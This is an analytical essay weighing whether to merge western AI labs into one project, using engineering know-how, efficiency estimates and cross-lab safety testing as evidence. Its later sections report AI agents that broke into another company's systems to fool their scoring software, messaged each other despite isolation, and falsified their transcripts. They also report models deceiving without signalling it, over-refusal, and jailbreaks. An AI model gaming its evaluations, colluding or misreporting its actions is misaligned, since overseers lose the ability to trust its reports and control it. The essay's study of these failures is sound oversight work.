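Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They stress their uncertainty and call the piece a rough research note. They say they could be wrong if regulation failed to restrain racing between companies, if only a single project could be made secure, or if somebody designed robust checks on that project's power. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They give reduced innovation one line and no estimate, so their verdict would stand even if a merger lost no engineering skill.

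Xavier O'Rourke put more weight on skill in his reply to them on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. He argued that a project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to promote, which internal tools to build and how to debug a training run. A badly run organisation might make much less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of its budget. If there are several companies, the best-managed can pull ahead, but a monopoly's progress depends on whatever management it happens to have. His gut feeling was that full consolidation was more likely to slow progress than speed it up. Hadshar tentatively agreed, but said she might change her mind if the central project had a lot more computing power.

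### One attempt or five

A different argument for centralising treats each attempt to build advanced AI as a gamble. The commenter in the LessWrong discussion compares it to drawing from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. On this view, a bad draw does more harm than a good draw can repair, because people are easier to kill or extort than to defend. Each additional project adds another draw. If each project carried a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the commenter's example figure, the chance that at least one of five independent projects went wrong would be about 23 per cent.

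A defender of several projects replied that a single responsible laboratory could change how all the others behaved, either by finding a solution to alignment or by producing convincing evidence that standard training makes models seek power. The defender would prefer five projects, two of which have a solution, to one project with a two-in-five chance of finding it. If each of five laboratories independently had a 40 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about 92 per cent of the time.

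Both figures depend on the laboratories' attempts being independent. If all five use similar methods, they will tend to fail or succeed together, and having five makes less difference. The good-apple reply also works only if the solution spreads before somebody else's bad system does serious harm, which is where secrecy between rivals matters most. The critic thought that a shared solution would have a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, but did not expect companies to share one. The defender later became more worried about racing, and concluded that two projects are probably better than one, and also better than six.

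### Slower progress as a merit

If AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, a single project that is poor at inventing new methods might be what is needed, although most people who warn that a monopoly would lose skill assume that this would be bad. One participant in the LessWrong discussion called a massive slowdown in capabilities the most important effect of centralising. One of the original post's authors accepted that the post had treated slowness only as a drawback, and called the other position reasonable. The author still did not favour bureaucracy that slows everything and makes people less competent across the board, because reducing risk also takes competence.

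The participants tested the claim against the history of nuclear fusion research. By one account, researchers in the 1960s were learning quickly from many designs until supporters of the tokamak, a ring-shaped reactor, persuaded governments to fund one very large machine instead of many small devices, and progress became very slow. Others answered that the early designs had lacked the magnets, materials and electronics they needed, so perhaps fusion became centralised because it was hard. One participant estimated, from Wikipedia, that about half of today's fusion companies use designs other than the tokamak, many of them from the 1960s. If so, the centralised programme neglected ideas that investors now consider worth another try. Nobody in the exchange could show that those designs would have worked sooner.

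If centralising did have that effect on AI, the loss of engineering skill and the loss of safety skill should be judged separately. A person who wants slower progress should call it a success if a merged project lost the ability to find new training methods but kept its best testers. If the project kept its training experts and lost its testers, the same person should call it a disaster, even though fewer people had left.

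The two kinds of skill overlap in practice. An engineer who senses that a training run is about to fail may also be the first to notice a model behaving oddly under test. Accidental slowness is a poor substitute for MacAskill's deliberate pause. A clumsy project does everything slowly, including safety research, and may still release a model too early. It would be slower than any foreign rival that had not centralised, and could lose the lead it needed in order to pause.

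### How long a one-off gain would last

A calculation with illustrative numbers can compare what a merger would gain with what it might lose. Efficiency here means how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of computation. Suppose the separate laboratories improve their efficiency 3-fold every year. Merging doubles efficiency at once, because each laboratory brings techniques the others lacked. But with fewer independent teams, the merged project improves only 2.5-fold a year.

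After *t* years the separate laboratories would have reached 3^t, and the merged project 2 × 2.5^t. The two are equal when

t = ln 2 / ln(3/2.5) ≈ 3.8 years.

After that, the separate laboratories would have been ahead. The answer is sensitive to both assumptions.

| Immediate gain from pooling | Merged project improves 2.8-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.0 years | 3.8 years | 1.7 years |
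| 1.5-fold (secrets partly overlap) | 5.9 years | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 1.2-fold (secrets mostly overlap) | 2.6 years | 1.0 year | 0.4 years |

If the laboratories already know nearly the same things, they have little to pool, and even a mild slowdown soon cancels the gain. If their secrets differ a lot and the slowdown is slight, the merger leaves a net gain for a decade, which may be longer than anyone in this debate is planning for.

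The same numbers give a rough estimate of how long the merged project could pause before a rival caught up. At 3-fold a year, a doubling of efficiency equals about seven and a half months of progress. If the project stopped on its first day, an outside rival that had been level with the old laboratories would take that long to catch up. If the project carried on for a year before stopping, its lead would be down to about five and a half months, and after two years to three and a half. A government that wanted secrets pooled mainly to make a pause possible would do better to merge the laboratories shortly before it meant to stop. That would be difficult to arrange, because a merger takes time and nobody knows the date in advance.

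Extra chips could hide the decline. If the project's training runs were also three times larger, as MacAskill suggests, and it kept that advantage, the separate laboratories would take nearly ten years to overtake it. For most of that time its models would be the best available, even though it was learning more slowly than the laboratories it had replaced.

A supporter of merging should challenge the assumption that the merged project would improve more slowly each year. Rivals rediscover one another's results every year, so sharing would save duplicated work each year, in addition to the initial doubling. That gain might outweigh the loss of independent teams, in which case the merged project would improve faster than the separate laboratories and never fall behind. The 2.5 in the example has to account for both effects, and nobody has measured it for AI.

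### Pooling without a monopoly

The best reply to the case for merging is that rivals can share the knowledge that matters without merging. An outside body can pass warnings between them. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which one auditor tests the models of several developers, who agree to stop if any model fails. None of them would have to reveal how it builds its models. The auditor could also learn which faults recur across companies' models. Companies could report incidents to one another directly, too.

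Regulation could make companies disclose more of what they know. According to InfoCom, the paper by Hinton and his co-authors proposes placing auditors inside the leading companies and requiring them to report how fast they are progressing, how they divide their research spending and how much of their research AI systems carry out. Governments could also monitor high-stakes experiments and interrupt them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the head of Anthropic wants a government agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leading developer sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Competitors would get a working model to study, and the leader would keep a limited advantage.

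AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes the widest sharing of research. In its recommended scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. This would pool more written knowledge than any merger, since outsiders would get it too, and it would increase the number of independent teams. But it requires an international agreement at least as ambitious as MacAskill's treaty, and people who want to misuse AI could also read the research.

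In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter who brought up the urn objected that such demanding regulation amounts to centralising, because one authority decides who may train which models and how. One of the original post's authors replied that gatekeeping is importantly different from giving one project sole control of the technology. The difference is large for practical knowledge, because even under a strict regulator, five teams would still train models, make their own mistakes and hire one another's staff.

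Agreements and audits would transfer less knowledge than a merger could, because they pass on only what a company can write down, and usually only what somebody has thought to ask for. A disclosure form could not have replaced the weeks that the Glasgow physicists spent with their Russian colleague. Sharing a secret also creates more places from which it can leak. The same commenter supposed that a thief had a 50 per cent chance of robbing one central project, but only a 33 per cent chance at each of three companies, because the thief would have to divide the effort. The chance of robbing at least one of the three would still be about 70 per cent. The commenter admits that these numbers are made up, but a valuable recipe is probably easier to steal when three companies hold it than when it is kept in one well-guarded place.

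A merger therefore has its clearest advantage over regulation where the knowledge is tacit. The advantage is much weaker for recipes, test results and known faults, because a law or a contract could get separate laboratories to disclose them. In the invented example at the start, a duty to report the faulty training step would have been enough, along with some protection from the customers the laboratory was afraid of alarming.

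## Engineering know-how: how much it differs between laboratories and how fast it spreads

If a merger's main advantage is passing on skills that nobody can write down, the size of that advantage depends on how much engineering skill is of that kind. Companies seldom describe their training runs in enough detail to tell. One exception is *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open-weight models. The playbook explains how the company built one such model, SmolLM3, and what went wrong. SmolLM3 is small, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and was trained on 11 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). Earlier trial runs on 100 billion tokens had looked promising.

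### Four faults in one training run

Training speed collapsed within hours of the launch on 384 chips. The engineers found that their 24 terabytes of training text had overfilled a shared storage system, which kept moving some of the data to slower storage. They copied the data onto every machine and kept a spare machine loaded in case one failed, but the speed still dropped at intervals. This time the cause was the program that fed text to the chips. It built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so short trials had hardly shown the problem.

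They swapped in an older program, and the loss curve became noisy, which reminded them of a bug they had seen a few years earlier. The older program was reading long documents straight through, so a single bad code file could fill a whole batch and make the loss jump.

The fourth fault did the most damage. After the relaunch the loss fell smoothly and nothing in the logs looked wrong. But at about a trillion tokens the model scored worse on tests than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team reviewed the few changes it had not tested separately, and suspected the code that splits a model across two chips. Both chips were starting from the same random numbers, when each needed its own. The fix took a couple of lines of code, but the team had to restart the run from the beginning.

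The invented engineer who distrusted her normal-looking charts was in much the same position as the Hugging Face team, except that she had a hunch, while the team had saved test results from an earlier model and a list of what had changed since. This suggests that good records can reveal some of the problems people think it takes instinct to notice. All four repairs are now public, so any team can avoid those faults without encountering them first. The noisy loss fits this explanation less well, since the team found its cause quickly only because somebody remembered the old bug.

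The playbook can't show how much tacit skill it leaves out, because it contains only what Hugging Face could put into words. SmolLM3 is also tiny compared with frontier models, and Hugging Face says that instabilities, which nobody fully understands, become more common in larger training runs.

### Data, reinforcement learning and small experiments

Much of the other skill in the playbook is knowing which sensible ideas will fail. For example, training small models on scientific papers helps them little and can make them worse, apparently because the style is so narrow. An early Hugging Face chat model, trained on a science-heavy collection that seemed excellent in theory, answered "How are you?" with equations. The engineers noticed this by chatting with it, and put together a set of everyday conversations to fix it.

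Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, is easy to get subtly wrong, and a small arithmetic mistake can waste days of computing. Hugging Face therefore advises most teams to use shared software libraries instead of writing the algorithms themselves. Putting know-how into code has clearly worked here, because a newcomer who installs the library benefits from what other people learned from their mistakes.

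No team can test every choice at full size, so engineers have to decide which small experiments to trust, and that judgment seems harder to write down. The faulty random numbers were also present in SmolLM3's trial runs, but the results looked reasonable and nobody questioned them. Engineers who have had this happen presumably learn which differences between a trial and a full run are dangerous, but may not be able to list them all.

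In its playbook, Hugging Face concludes that teams learn to train models by doing it, and that a team that trains one every quarter will improve much faster than a team that trains one a year. It cites the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. This is practitioners' opinion and nobody has measured it, but it is close to the lesson Scott drew from the mango tree. Hugging Face also estimates that two or three people with enough chips could now pre-train a model like Meta's Llama 3. If that is roughly right, a single project could easily afford the salaries of a dozen such teams, though it might be less willing to give each of them the chips.

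### 809 models and one equation

One company's account says little about how far laboratories differ. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this for 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had the amount of computation that went into training and the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They fitted one equation to all of them:

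Y_i = β₀ + β_c log(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y_i | Model *i*'s test score in log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where *y* is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing. This scale allows for the fact that no score can pass 100 per cent |
| β₀ | A constant that sets the starting level |
| β_c log(c_i) | The effect of computation. The study calculates c_i as 6 × parameters × training tokens |
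| δ_t | The effect of the period, meaning progress that all developers share |
| ν_j | The effect of the company, meaning how much better company *j*'s models score than small developers' models with the same computation in the same period |
| ε_i | Whatever is left over for that particular model |

The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so ten times as much computation would lift a model from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Dividing another effect by β_c turns it into an equivalent amount of computation. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025, for example, is 0.692, which gives

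M = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5.

A developer in the first year of the data would have needed about 7.5 times as much computation to reach the same score.

Across all 809 models, computation explains 32 per cent of the differences in score, and the company that built the model explains about 14 per cent. The paper's main estimate for the company's share is 14 to 18 per cent, but the share reaches 34 per cent in some narrower samples of major developers. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its computation as a small developer does, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. The paper finds this advantage mainly in small, cheap models.

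For frontier models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to computation. They compare the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much computation. They attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance to computation and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's.

This comparison sets an old model against a new one, so it doesn't show how much engineers' skill matters between rivals with similar numbers of chips in the same month. Skill could still decide which of them leads, so losing some of it in a merger could matter. The equation also attributes the whole 5,000-fold increase to computation, although people had to keep the larger clusters running. If a storage fault halves a laboratory's training speed, the same chips do half the computation in the same time. In the equation, this would appear as a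 smaller run rather than as less skill. Runs that failed altogether are missing because the data cover only released models.

The study is weakest on the laboratories a merger would be most likely to combine. Its estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to rule out their having no advantage over small developers. A separate regression on 61 larger models from major developers allows a rough comparison. Its coefficients imply that OpenAI was about 1.7 times as efficient as Anthropic, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were all within a factor of about seven of one another. The paper does not give these ratios itself. If they are roughly right, sharing secrets would help the least efficient laboratory a great deal and the most efficient one much less, unless the gains from different laboratories' techniques are cumulative. The doubling in the break-even example is within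 that range, but so are much smaller gains.

Even those ratios depend on outsiders' estimates of the computation used for the large closed models. Computation remains the largest contributor at the frontier when the models that rely on those estimates are removed. The data also stop in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, so they miss most of the skill that laboratories have since gained in reinforcement learning. The company effect combines engineering talent with the benefits of good datasets and of training on a stronger model's output. Datasets would be easy to pool, but nobody knows how much of the 14 per cent comes from them.

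### A 41-fold gap between models

Differences between models from the same company were larger than the average difference between companies. After removing the effects of computation, period and company, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. They pooled models from ten major developers, so not every developer necessarily has a gap that wide.

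The gap may mean that engineers can't tell in advance which runs will turn out well. Progress would then need many independent attempts, which several competing laboratories provide. The SmolLM3 story fits this explanation. But the gap remains after the equation subtracts everything a company's models have in common. Companies must therefore already produce a lot of variety on their own, and a single project presumably could too.

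A rough calculation helps separate the two. If the entire gap were luck, spread in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of five attempts would typically be about five times as efficient as an average one, and the best of twenty about fifteen times. Who owns the attempts does not affect this result. A project that merged five laboratories would therefore lose nothing if it kept up their combined number of runs, but a project would lose much if it replaced twenty medium-sized runs with a single giant one.

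But luck can't account for all of it. Some models score badly on a general test because their developers built them for something else. On a difficult mathematics test the gap was 186-fold, which suggests that only some developers had aimed at mathematics. GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model but still had the highest score in the data. The leftover term also includes errors in the computation estimates. The benefit of repeated attempts is therefore probably smaller than calculated.

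On balance the figure supports the second reading, at least for ordinary variation in data, settings and purpose. It is poor evidence about bets on new methods, because a company's leaders may allow fifty versions of an approach they believe in but refuse to try one they doubt. OpenAI's early bet on reasoning models reflected this kind of disagreement over which approach to pursue, and the study excluded the resulting models.

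### How far behind the followers are

Know-how that spreads within months would be hard for a merger to destroy, since many other people would soon have it. The usual evidence for how fast it spreads is the lag between closed models and the best open-weight ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of four months on an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score. In October 2025 Epoch had found an average of three months.

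Other measured lags are slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a visual reasoning test based on furniture assembly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

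The gap may also be closing faster each time the field changes direction. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each begun by a closed model. They find that open models matched that model in about half the time it had taken in the era before. OpenAI's first reasoning model led for eight and a half months, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, led for less than five. The trend rests on only three eras, however, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the tests for each one partly by taste. They also say they still use Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although an open model may beat it on their composite score.

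That preference points to a general weakness in these figures. Developers can train towards public tests, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that the real gap may be almost twice what such tests show. Closed laboratories also leave some of their best models unreleased. Doubling the estimates would turn Epoch's four months into eight, and the longer ones into a year or slightly more.

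### What a copy leaves out

A follower can match a leader's model soon after its release and still be far behind in skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several ways for a follower to catch up. Researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct methods from public information, and sometimes they start work after learning only that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

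Many followers also start from someone else's published design. Qwen's first models began with the architecture of Meta's Llama, and the Chinese developer Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's architecture. Hugging Face points out that a team that does this benefits from years of debugging by many organisations, whereas a team that starts from scratch has to rediscover every problem.

Followers can also train on a leading model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut a follower's computation several-fold. But an engineer who trains on Claude's answers doesn't learn how Anthropic rescued a failing training run. Distillation copies what the model can do but not most of the engineering knowledge behind it, so the four-month lag probably makes know-how seem to spread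 faster than it does.

Spending on experiments also suggests that followers can't simply take over a leader's methods. If they could, they would need few trials of their own. But MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies with far less computing power than the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Some of those experiments may be original research, and the spending totals don't separate that from work to reproduce existing methods. Still, the pattern resembles the Glasgow physicists' long struggle to repeat the sapphire measurements.

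Some of the lag, however, reflects differences in resources rather than know-how, because followers tend to have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. A follower with equal resources might catch up sooner.

### Researchers who change employers

Tacit skill is most likely to spread when staff change jobs, and they move both into and out of the large laboratories. Epoch mentions moves from OpenAI to Mistral, a smaller French company, and from universities to the large laboratories, which also pay enough to hire staff away from one another.

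The most conspicuous test of whether know-how moves with researchers came when Meta hired large numbers of them from its rivals. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, against 155.3 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 156.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had both come out one or two months earlier. The margins of error overlap almost completely. jhallard had taken Meta's earlier failure to rejoin the leaders as a sign that skill belongs to teams and doesn't move with individuals, but that conclusion now looks premature.

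Meta also had plenty of chips and money, so its recovery doesn't show how much the recruits contributed. Benchmark scores also don't show whether the new teams work together as well as the ones their members left. Still, a company that had fallen behind hired people from several competitors and produced a competitive model fairly soon afterwards, which is roughly what a merged project would have to do. This is modest evidence that a merger need not ruin engineering skill. But Meta recruited people who chose to come and could leave out anyone it didn't want, while a project that had to absorb five whole laboratories would have neither advantage.

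### If there were only one laboratory to copy

If know-how spreads quickly, laboratories' existing knowledge is a weaker argument both for and against merging them. If rivals are only months apart, a merger would pool fewer secrets than its supporters suppose, and any knowledge lost in it would probably survive elsewhere. Skill in keeping very large clusters running may be an exception, since only a few companies operate them.

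New know-how, however, spreads in the way Epoch describes only if there are several laboratories. Researchers take what they know to competitors, and a rival's success can embarrass sceptical managers into trying a method. Epoch thinks many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, have come from the companies with the most computing power, which is some evidence that small outsiders don't do most of the inventing. But Epoch also credits DeepSeek with important techniques for saving computation, and suggests that a shortage of chips pushed such companies towards risky ideas. The large laboratories benefit when these ideas work, because they read what others publish.

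A single project could reproduce some of this. Its teams could read one another's code, which is faster than waiting for news to spread informally, and its managers could move people between teams. If the ban on frontier training did not cover smaller models, the project could keep borrowing know-how from outsiders who work at that scale. It would get less help with problems that appear only in very large runs, because nobody outside would encounter them. SmolLM3's growing index was a small-scale example of such a problem.

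The very large training runs in MacAskill's plan could also make the project cautious. Epoch observes that a laboratory with a much larger training run loses much more if a risky idea fails, so it has a reason to stick to methods it trusts. The project's managers could set aside a fixed share of the chips for medium-sized runs that test methods they doubt, but they would have to defend that share whenever the main run fell behind schedule.

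## Safety practice: what separate laboratories and outside researchers find

A fault in a training run usually shows up eventually in the model's scores, as the duplicated random numbers at Hugging Face did. But a wrong judgement about safety can go unnoticed until the model does harm, especially if the people who trained the model also choose the tests, mark the answers and decide whether the results are good enough. A second opinion should therefore be worth more in safety work than almost anywhere else in a laboratory. A single project would have no rival laboratories to provide one, but it could still use outside testers who don't build models.

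### What safety staff have to judge

Part of the skill is knowing when a test score is misleading. OpenAI (2025) described a test in which models were told to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then reported that a friend was having a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. Under the test's scoring rules, this was a failure to follow instructions, but OpenAI's staff sensibly counted it as a success.

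Software marks many of these tests because there are too many answers for people to read. In another test, a landlord who despises certain tenants asks what he can say to them without breaking anti-discrimination law. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. The larger Claude Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants and explained the fair-housing rules, and the software marked it as complying with a harmful request. OpenAI's researchers found errors like this by reading many answers themselves. They concluded that marking errors accounted for most of the apparent gap on that test between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models.

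Reading transcripts for odd behaviour takes similar judgement. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that it used simple monitoring of these chains to catalogue cheating in its own tests. But models differ in how openly they reason. OpenAI found that its o3 model usually stated outright that it was going to lie, while Opus 4 often deceived without any language of deception in its reasoning. Someone who had learned to spot deception in o3's transcripts could easily miss it in Opus 4's.

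Deciding when a model is safe enough to release is the least settled part of safety practice. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared companies' safety commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version a start-up releases to learn from. Companies adopt a rule before they can fully justify it, then revise it when they see what goes wrong. He thought this approach might be the best hope in a field where mature research could take decades.

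The tests behind such decisions are also a limited guide to how a model will behave in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an example from that summer, when limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. A monopoly could learn in the same way, since OpenAI found these failures without a rival or an outsider.

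### Differences between laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have made different choices about what a model should do when it is unsure of a fact. OpenAI asked models from both companies about real people, without letting them search the web. The Claude models hardly ever made things up, but they refused to answer almost ten times as often as OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made more things up. On a second set of factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Refusing more often therefore prevented many errors, but the answers the Claude models did give were no more reliable than o3's. The difference matters less in ordinary products, because all the models do very well on such questions when they can search the web.

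The companies also use different methods to shape a model's character in post-training. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and Thinking Machines Lab generated over 300,000 scenarios in which such principles conflict. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of these scenarios, but so did models from the same company. As with efficiency, some of the variety would exist even under a single owner.

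A third difference is in what companies check. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the best overall grade and led five of the six areas. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider range of outside testers. A merged project could combine the two companies' strengths.

The same index shows that competition has not brought the weakest companies' safety practice up to the standard of the best. Reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, even though the leaders' methods were partly public and these companies had the chance to copy them. The ranking does change, as Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

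### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each used the other's ordinary developer access, with some external safety filters relaxed, and they published their results on the same day in August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic took part because much of the work on such tests happens inside companies, which publish it late or never, leaving room for blind spots. They added that no single team could explore all the useful ideas for tests.

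| | Anthropic tests OpenAI's models | OpenAI tests Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main method | A Claude-based auditor plays users in long simulated conversations, and another Claude model scores them | Existing OpenAI tests of conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements and scheming |
| Best result | o3 was often as well behaved as Anthropic's best public models, or better | Claude kept to its original instructions about as well as o3, or slightly better |
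| Worst result | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude refused up to 70 per cent of some factual questions and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 |

The Claude models were most vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse) that phrased harmful requests as questions about history. Anthropic also found that every model except OpenAI's o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In the worst conversations, models from both companies gradually came to endorse what looked like a user's delusions.

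The exercise is only modest evidence that a rival finds problems a developer has missed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and that its own tests had shown the strength of its reasoning models. It considered the unusual scenarios more novel, such as those that tempted a model to leak evidence of wrongdoing to journalists. Anthropic said it had gained new evidence about its models' robustness and how well they follow instructions. When OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer, Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off was much better at withholding it than the larger Opus 4 with reasoning on, which must have been puzzling.

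Both companies learned a lot about their own tests. Anthropic had built its auditing software for Claude, and the software gave models their instructions for using tools as plain text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with these tools in about 6 per cent of transcripts, almost certainly because of this format. OpenAI's marking software also made more mistakes on the Claude models, which tended to decline requests less bluntly than it was designed to handle. A company that tests only its own models could miss either fault for years, because it adjusts its tests and models to each other.

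This is a good reason to keep models with separate origins, though it doesn't show that they need separate owners. The exercise was also limited, because Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and its software could not run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Bowman and colleagues expect close collaborations to remain a small part of their safety testing because the logistics are so demanding. They think publishing test materials for anyone to use can have a wider effect, and doing so would help outside testers as much as rival laboratories.

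### Faults that need a look inside the model

Each company saw only what the other's models wrote, but some research requires training a model as well. One example is research on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. This matters to everyone who adapts models, because a customer who trains a model for one purpose could make it behave worse in areas they never thought to test.

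Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether any of several learning schedules would teach a model the narrow behaviour without the wider damage. They found no strong case in which a model learned its narrow task equally well and behaved better in general. They also recorded activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a prompt. Activations from before the narrow training could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this also works on the largest models, a developer could find a model's weak points before letting customers retrain it.

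Researchers can't see a model's activations through an ordinary developer account. They need either open weights or a degree of access that companies seldom give to outsiders. A single project that banned capable open-weight models could therefore lose research on activations, even if it invited plenty of outside testing. This research doesn't require competing frontier laboratories, however.

### Six days at OpenAI

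In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spend six days on its premises, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts and talked to nine of its researchers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

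Wijk and colleagues' most useful contribution was probably their conclusion that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Removing those tasks might have helped prevent attempts to fool the scoring software, but hiding the solutions more carefully would not have helped much.

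They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, showed an agent running one command when it had run another. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the reasoning they read was about fooling the scoring software, never people. Even so, this is a problem for safety staff, who depend on transcripts to learn what a model did.

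No one can tell how much of this OpenAI would have worked out alone. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. The outsiders' account ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that signs of trouble had been visible inside the company well before the attack. Somebody at OpenAI therefore had the access needed to notice them. An outsider working there in June might have taken them more seriously or overlooked them too.

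OpenAI decided what the investigation covered. It chose the dates and agreed to seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well the safeguards had worked. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they pointed out.

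LessWrong readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* disagreed about whether the report should be called independent. One thought it should not, because METR and Redwood could examine the next incident only if OpenAI was willing to have them back. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited them back twice when the first batch of data proved inadequate.

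The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and it made errors that took the investigators some time to catch. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. One LessWrong commenter asked whether they had been allowed to use Claude or an open-weight model instead. Nobody in the discussion knew, but those alternatives at least existed. A single project with one family of models would have to use models from that same family to investigate its agents.

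### Evaluators with a desk in the laboratory

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Outside testers typically examine a model shortly before its release. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company decides to deploy a model. They could then learn some of the unwritten knowledge involved in safety work while remaining free to disagree with the company.

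Anthropic's later agreement with METR comes fairly close to that description. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic staff may tell them nearly anything except user data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can redact information in a few categories fixed in advance.

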